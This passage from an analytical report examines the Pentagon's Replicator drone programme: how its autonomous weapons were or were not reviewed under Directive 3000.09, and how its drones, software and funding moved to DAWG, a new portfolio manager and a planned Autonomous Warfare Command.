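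The group software had even less time, because DIU announced the ACT suppliers a little more than nine months before the deadline. If the two senior reviews took an assumed two months each, about five months would remain to build the software, test it with drones from several companies and train troops. The Department of Defense requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", whatever buying procedure an office uses. That analysis is especially important for a swarm, because drones that work well separately can interfere with one another as a group. It is also hard to speed up, because testers need to run many drones together under jamming, in different places and with different losses.

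The Wall Street Journal's sources said DIU bought machines and software without rigorous testing. If so, that alone would not break the directive, which requires test results before fielding rather than before purchase. But it would leave less time to fix problems found in later tests, and a department that has already paid for hundreds of drones has a reason to accept a marginal result.

Hicks and Sherman quote an August 2024 speech in which Hicks denied that Replicator's speed meant carelessness. She contrasted its method with building fighter jets before their design was finished, adding, "We know what acquisition malpractice looks like." Her point was that the programme saved time by running approvals in parallel.

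This could well speed up a review. According to Kahn, some Pentagon leaders had treated the old directive as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems, partly because the purpose of the review was unclear. With the new flow chart and working group, developers could find out early whether they needed approval. Replicator also had unusually direct access to the people involved. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, advised Hicks's team on which systems could be ready in time. Admiral Grady, who co-chaired the programme's steering group, held one of the three votes in each senior review. Hicks said the group also included the heads of the main Pentagon offices, presumably including the under secretaries who held the other two votes.

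These advantages save time on meetings and paperwork but not on sea trials. Lawyers can study a weapon while engineers test it, but the officials who give the second approval need the test results first. A clear procedure is most useful when a weapon is nearly ready, which several of Replicator's systems were not.

The deadline may also have made the drones less autonomous. A manager in a hurry could avoid both senior reviews by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets, and Replicator favoured products that already worked this way. Managers would have had the same incentive to read "specific target group" as broadly as possible, because any borderline case they called semi-autonomous needed no senior approval.

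The directive also offers little protection against schedule pressure when the deputy secretary sponsors a programme, because the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in an urgent case. Hicks sponsored Replicator and had publicly staked her reputation on its timetable, though this doesn't suggest that she granted a waiver.

### What the silence could mean

The simplest explanation for the lack of public information about reviews is that Replicator's weapons did not need any. This fits the named drones, because the scouts are unarmed and operators could select targets for the loitering munitions. It also fits the state of the shared software, which was still a prototype when the first drones arrived. The 2019 statement shows that for years no weapon had required senior review, even though the military used many guided munitions.

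Another possibility is that officials reviewed some weapons in secret. The department treated the subject as classified in 2023 and refused to discuss any particular weapon, so outsiders could not tell whether it had approved any. This explanation is more plausible for the classified strike weapons than for the Switchblade. Bajak reported in November 2023 that scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years, so at least some people in the department expected to need the review procedure.

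Officials may also have read the rule loosely, by treating a type of target as a specific group of targets or by classifying a drone by its intended use when it could do much more. The rule's ambiguities allow this, and Anduril's two descriptions of the Altius show how easily it could happen. But there is no direct evidence that anyone did so for Replicator, and it would be unfair to infer it from secrecy alone. Each of the three explanations could be true of different machines.

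Observing a drone in combat might not show whether it selected its own targets. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had selected their own targets, according to Just Security, but the manufacturer, STM, disputed this. To find out, an investigator needs to know what the operator ordered before launch and which functions were switched on.

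The Congressional Research Service says the defence secretary must report to Congress's defence committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress later required the reports to cover legal reviews as well, according to AGORA. It also required notice of any waiver, but only after Replicator's deadline had passed, so lawmakers may not have been told of an earlier one.

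A report that listed a Replicator weapon would prove that a review had taken place, but one that listed none would be harder to interpret, because it would omit both weapons that were properly exempt and weapons that officials had wrongly classified as semi-autonomous. Better evidence would come from the documents in which officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt, and from the software's settings and test logs. If the documents for a loitering munition limited it to vessels an operator had marked, and the logs showed that it broke off its attack when it lost track of them, the exemption would be sound. If the documents allowed it to attack any landing craft in an assigned area, the department should have sent it for senior review.

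## Who took over the drones, the software and the work

DIU could order drones and deliver them to soldiers, but it was not set up to keep supplying those soldiers for years afterwards. Long-term supply requires a transition, in which one of the armed services takes over a system from the office that developed it. The service has to fund the system from its own budget, train operators and mechanics, and arrange storage, repairs and replacements. Services plan their budgets more than a year ahead, so a prototype can pass its tests and still have no funding. Many projects end at this stage, which is known as the "valley of death".

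Services also hesitate because the purchase price is often the smaller part of the bill. Senator Mazie Hirono put the cost of sustaining a weapon, including training, storage and software updates, at about 70 per cent of its lifetime total on average, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), a hearing transcript. At that ratio, the full cost of a $100,000 drone is:

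$100,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ $333,000

Cheap drones should need less upkeep, since the military doesn't plan to keep them for long. Travis Metz, who ran Drone Dominance, a later programme to buy small attack drones, told Hirono he expected troops to use most of the drones in training within months. A service saves on repairs but has to keep buying replacements, so it still needs a regular budget line for drones.

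### The plan for handing over

Hicks tried to prepare for the handover by having the services nominate and buy most of the drones, partly with their own money, so that in theory they would already own them when DIU stepped back. The uncrewed boats and the shared software were harder to hand over, because DIU had run those competitions itself and needed another organization to continue the work. Because Replicator was not a program of record, a service could also accept one batch of drones and never order another.

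In August 2025, DIU described Replicator as a "prototype effort". On that view, DIU had done its part, and the services would decide on any large purchases. The description fits the boats and software better than the Switchblade 600, which was already on sale before Replicator.

### Where the drones went

The Army had the clearest claim to its share. Besides Allen's account of the brigade, a photograph in DefenseScoop's story on the transition shows a soldier of the 25th Infantry Division firing a Switchblade 600 during training in Hawaii. This is some evidence that the weapon reached a Pacific unit, although the caption links it to an Army requirement for loitering weapons and does not mention Replicator.

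The Ghost-X and C-100 scouts were for Army companies. The Army's fiscal 2027 budget request proposes a family of small drones, with particular types for squads, platoons, companies and larger units (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That would be the natural source of money for more scouts, but the Army may choose different models. The Marine Corps, the intended user of the Altius-600, would face the same decision.

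The boats faced more difficulty. In September 2025, just after Replicator's deadline, the Navy secretary ordered a 30-day review of all Navy and Marine Corps uncrewed programmes and paused new contracts and contract changes, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed*. The Navy then planned a single office for this work. Wilson (2025), in *Draft memo*, reported that an October draft would have moved 66 programmes into it. Particle News' *Navy stands up unmanned portfolio office* adds that the office would also have handled acquisition for Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but the draft was not a final decision.

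The Navy's reorganisation did not settle quickly. In June 2026, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) concluded that the Navy had to fix leadership and organisational problems to meet its urgent needs for such craft. In August the Navy removed the head of its drone programme after eight months (Navy Times, *Navy removes the head of its drone program*, 2026) and added a new manager above the existing office. These continuing changes make the office a poor place to leave an unfinished boat project.

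### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, according to the radio station WJBC, that a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would take over the lagging drone effort and had less than two years to deliver. In November, the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to DAWG, which was part of Special Operations Command, the headquarters for elite forces such as the Navy SEALs.

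Less than three months earlier, DIU had described a handover to the services. Both accounts can be true if the services kept the drones they had received while DAWG took over the contracts and unfinished projects. But a project that moves from one development office to another still needs a service to adopt it.

Officials regarded DAWG as a continuation of Replicator. "It's been renamed from Replicator, but the quality of it is the same," Admiral Paparo said that December, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG* (2025). He described simulations and live exercises, held away from the western Pacific to keep them secret. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said DAWG was working on larger one-way attack drones, while Drone Dominance bought small ones. Senator Wicker said DAWG would also take the lead on small uncrewed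 boats.

This division of work addresses the complaint that Replicator's named drones could not cross the Pacific, but it had not solved the problem by March 2026. That month Steven Marks, the Army general who had succeeded Donovan as director, told Hirono at the Senate committee that the military had to consider attack drones that could fly "a lot further than what we currently are designing". He offered to discuss DAWG's own work only in a classified setting.

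Less is known about what happened to the people. Allen and Beck had left by the time of the transfer, and the Pentagon's statement covered the portfolio but not DIU's remaining staff. *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks's written testimony (2026), describes a hand-selected team in which operators work beside engineers. One former official hoped DAWG would remember "the hard lessons learned by the Replicator team", among them that traditional contractors often can't expand production quickly. That concern suggests that most of the old team may not have moved to DAWG.

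The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and upkeep, so it was not meant for DAWG alone.

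By September 2026 the reconciliation bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass. Marks said he feared losing momentum if DAWG did not "get something" (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

The $1 billion may matter more in the long run, because money in the ordinary budget is easier to renew than a one-year surge. It is less than 2 per cent of the request but over four times DAWG's 2026 budget. However, the Pentagon requested it for research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, said such money can buy some equipment but typically does not pay for a large quantity of one item. If DAWG develops a good attack drone, someone else may have to find the money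 to buy thousands of them.

### The software after the prototypes

DIU's usual type of agreement often lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition. It is unclear whether it did this for any of the seven ACT and ORIENT suppliers. DAWG presumably inherited their projects with the rest of the portfolio.

No product seems to have become the military's common system by April 2026, three months after the orchestrator contest opened. That month, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said DAWG was testing "different systems and orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies.

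In September, Marks said soldiers of the 20th Special Forces Group in Alabama had told him they were using six to eight uncrewed systems in an exercise, each needing different skills, and wanted the military to settle on one or two. Those systems may not have come from Replicator, so this is weak evidence about ACT, but it does show that some troops still lacked the common controls ACT was supposed to provide.

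The soldiers would choose one or two systems, whereas DIU planned to connect many makers' machines through shared software. Choosing fewer systems makes training and repairs simpler, and the force doesn't have to wait for the shared software. But it gives up much of the variety and makes the force more dependent on a few companies. Marks wanted both fewer systems and common control interfaces, so the two approaches can be combined.

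### Defence against drones

Replicator 2 had a simpler handover. On August 27, 2025, Hegseth transferred its resources to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which he made the lead organisation for defences against small drones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Marks told senators that DAWG focused on attack while the task force developed defences and worked on training for them.

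The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase, apparently the DroneHunter F700, on January 11, 2026. The purchase shows that the project survived the move, but the announcement came more than 15 months after Austin chose the problem.

The task force also needs the military services to follow its advice. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began examining how far they had done so in testing, buying and using counter-drone equipment, according to its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026).

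### One manager for most drones

By the summer of 2026, Replicator's parts were spread among the services, DAWG and the task force. Hegseth put most of this work under one official through a Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), dated June 29 and released on July 1. The heads of DAWG and the task force joined the new manager's organisation, but their staff stayed where they were.

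Many of the manager's powers correspond to problems that had slowed Replicator:

| Problem during Replicator | Remedy in the June 2026 memo |
|---|---|
| Services resisted paying for the drones | The manager can direct changes to their drone budgets and have money moved between programmes |
| Makers used different controls and interfaces | The manager sets and enforces joint technical standards |
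| DIU had no legal power to classify information | The manager can make classification decisions |
| Companies did not know whom to approach | DIU is the main contact for industry |
| DIU reportedly bought systems without rigorous testing | The manager decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding |

The memo does not mention Replicator, so the comparison is an inference. The memo also leaves some of the old difficulties in place. Congress must still approve larger transfers of money. The deputy secretary settles budget disputes, so the arrangement still relies on a senior official's personal attention, which Kumar and Allen considered a weakness of Replicator. The services also keep the largest drone programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military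 services*).

Testing is a particular concern because the official who must deliver drones quickly also decides whether they are ready. An independent check would help, but Scanlon reported that Hegseth had cut civilian jobs at the Pentagon's testing office from 126 to 30, and that the office now oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route.

### Who answers for the software and the weapons

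In the June memo, Hegseth made the manager responsible for shared software by listing "Unmanned Autonomy/Artificial Intelligence/Swarming Software" among the categories the manager directs. This improves on Replicator, in which DIU could buy connecting software but could not make the services use it. But the memo does not name ACT or ORIENT, or set a date by which drones from different makers must work together.

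Responsibility for weapons review is less clear. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 in the memo, but nothing in the memo removes the senior reviews the directive requires. The manager sets safety certification standards. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must coordinate drone policy with the manager.

The directive requires the service or agency responsible for a weapon to submit it for review. That rule was easy to apply when the Army bought an Army drone. Now the portfolio manager may direct a programme, DAWG may develop the weapon and a service may sign the contract, and the memo does not specify which of them must request the review. The manager also decides when most drone programmes enter formal development, so the review has to happen before that decision.

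The memo creates an executive board to guide the manager. The deputy secretary chairs it, and its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for research and acquisition. These three also vote in senior reviews, which the deputy secretary can waive. The under secretary for policy, the only other official with a vote, is not on the board's initial list. As with Replicator's steering group, this overlap could speed up reviews, but it also means that people responsible for delivering drones will judge whether some of them are safe to field.

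Outside checks on DAWG may be weak too. The civilian office that oversees Special Operations Command's purchases "cannot effectively conduct program oversight", according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Monitoring of Acquisitions* (2026). The finding covers the command's acquisitions in general, but DAWG's secrecy makes the office's oversight more important.

### A command for autonomous warfare

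The portfolio manager buys and develops drones but does not command the troops who use them. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the two jobs closer together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", broadly the power to buy equipment and prepare forces as an armed service does. Special Operations Command already works similarly.

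A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth chose Owen West, then DIU's director, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, to lead the team. West also became chief executive of the portfolio manager's office and began reporting directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026). Hegseth had placed that office under the deputy secretary in June, so its chain of command changed within about three months.

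The command is meant to solve problems that a buying office cannot. Hegseth wants frontline units to test drones and work directly with engineers to improve them, and has ordered new military careers for people who specialise in autonomous systems. Each service will also set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). If this works, future drones will go to units that already have trained operators and a commander who wants them, whereas Replicator had to find such units as it went along.

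West and Strasiser want the command to reach its first usable stage by October 1, 2027. In a November 30 memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, they planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. The milestones Vincent lists do not cover shared software or weapons review.

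Creating a new unified combatant command with these powers requires legislation. The idea has some support in Congress, where a Senate proposal for a robotics command came about three weeks before Hegseth's June memo, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might be enough to open a headquarters and staff it. But Hegseth cannot delegate powers that only Congress can grant, and a later defense secretary could revoke any authority he had delegated.
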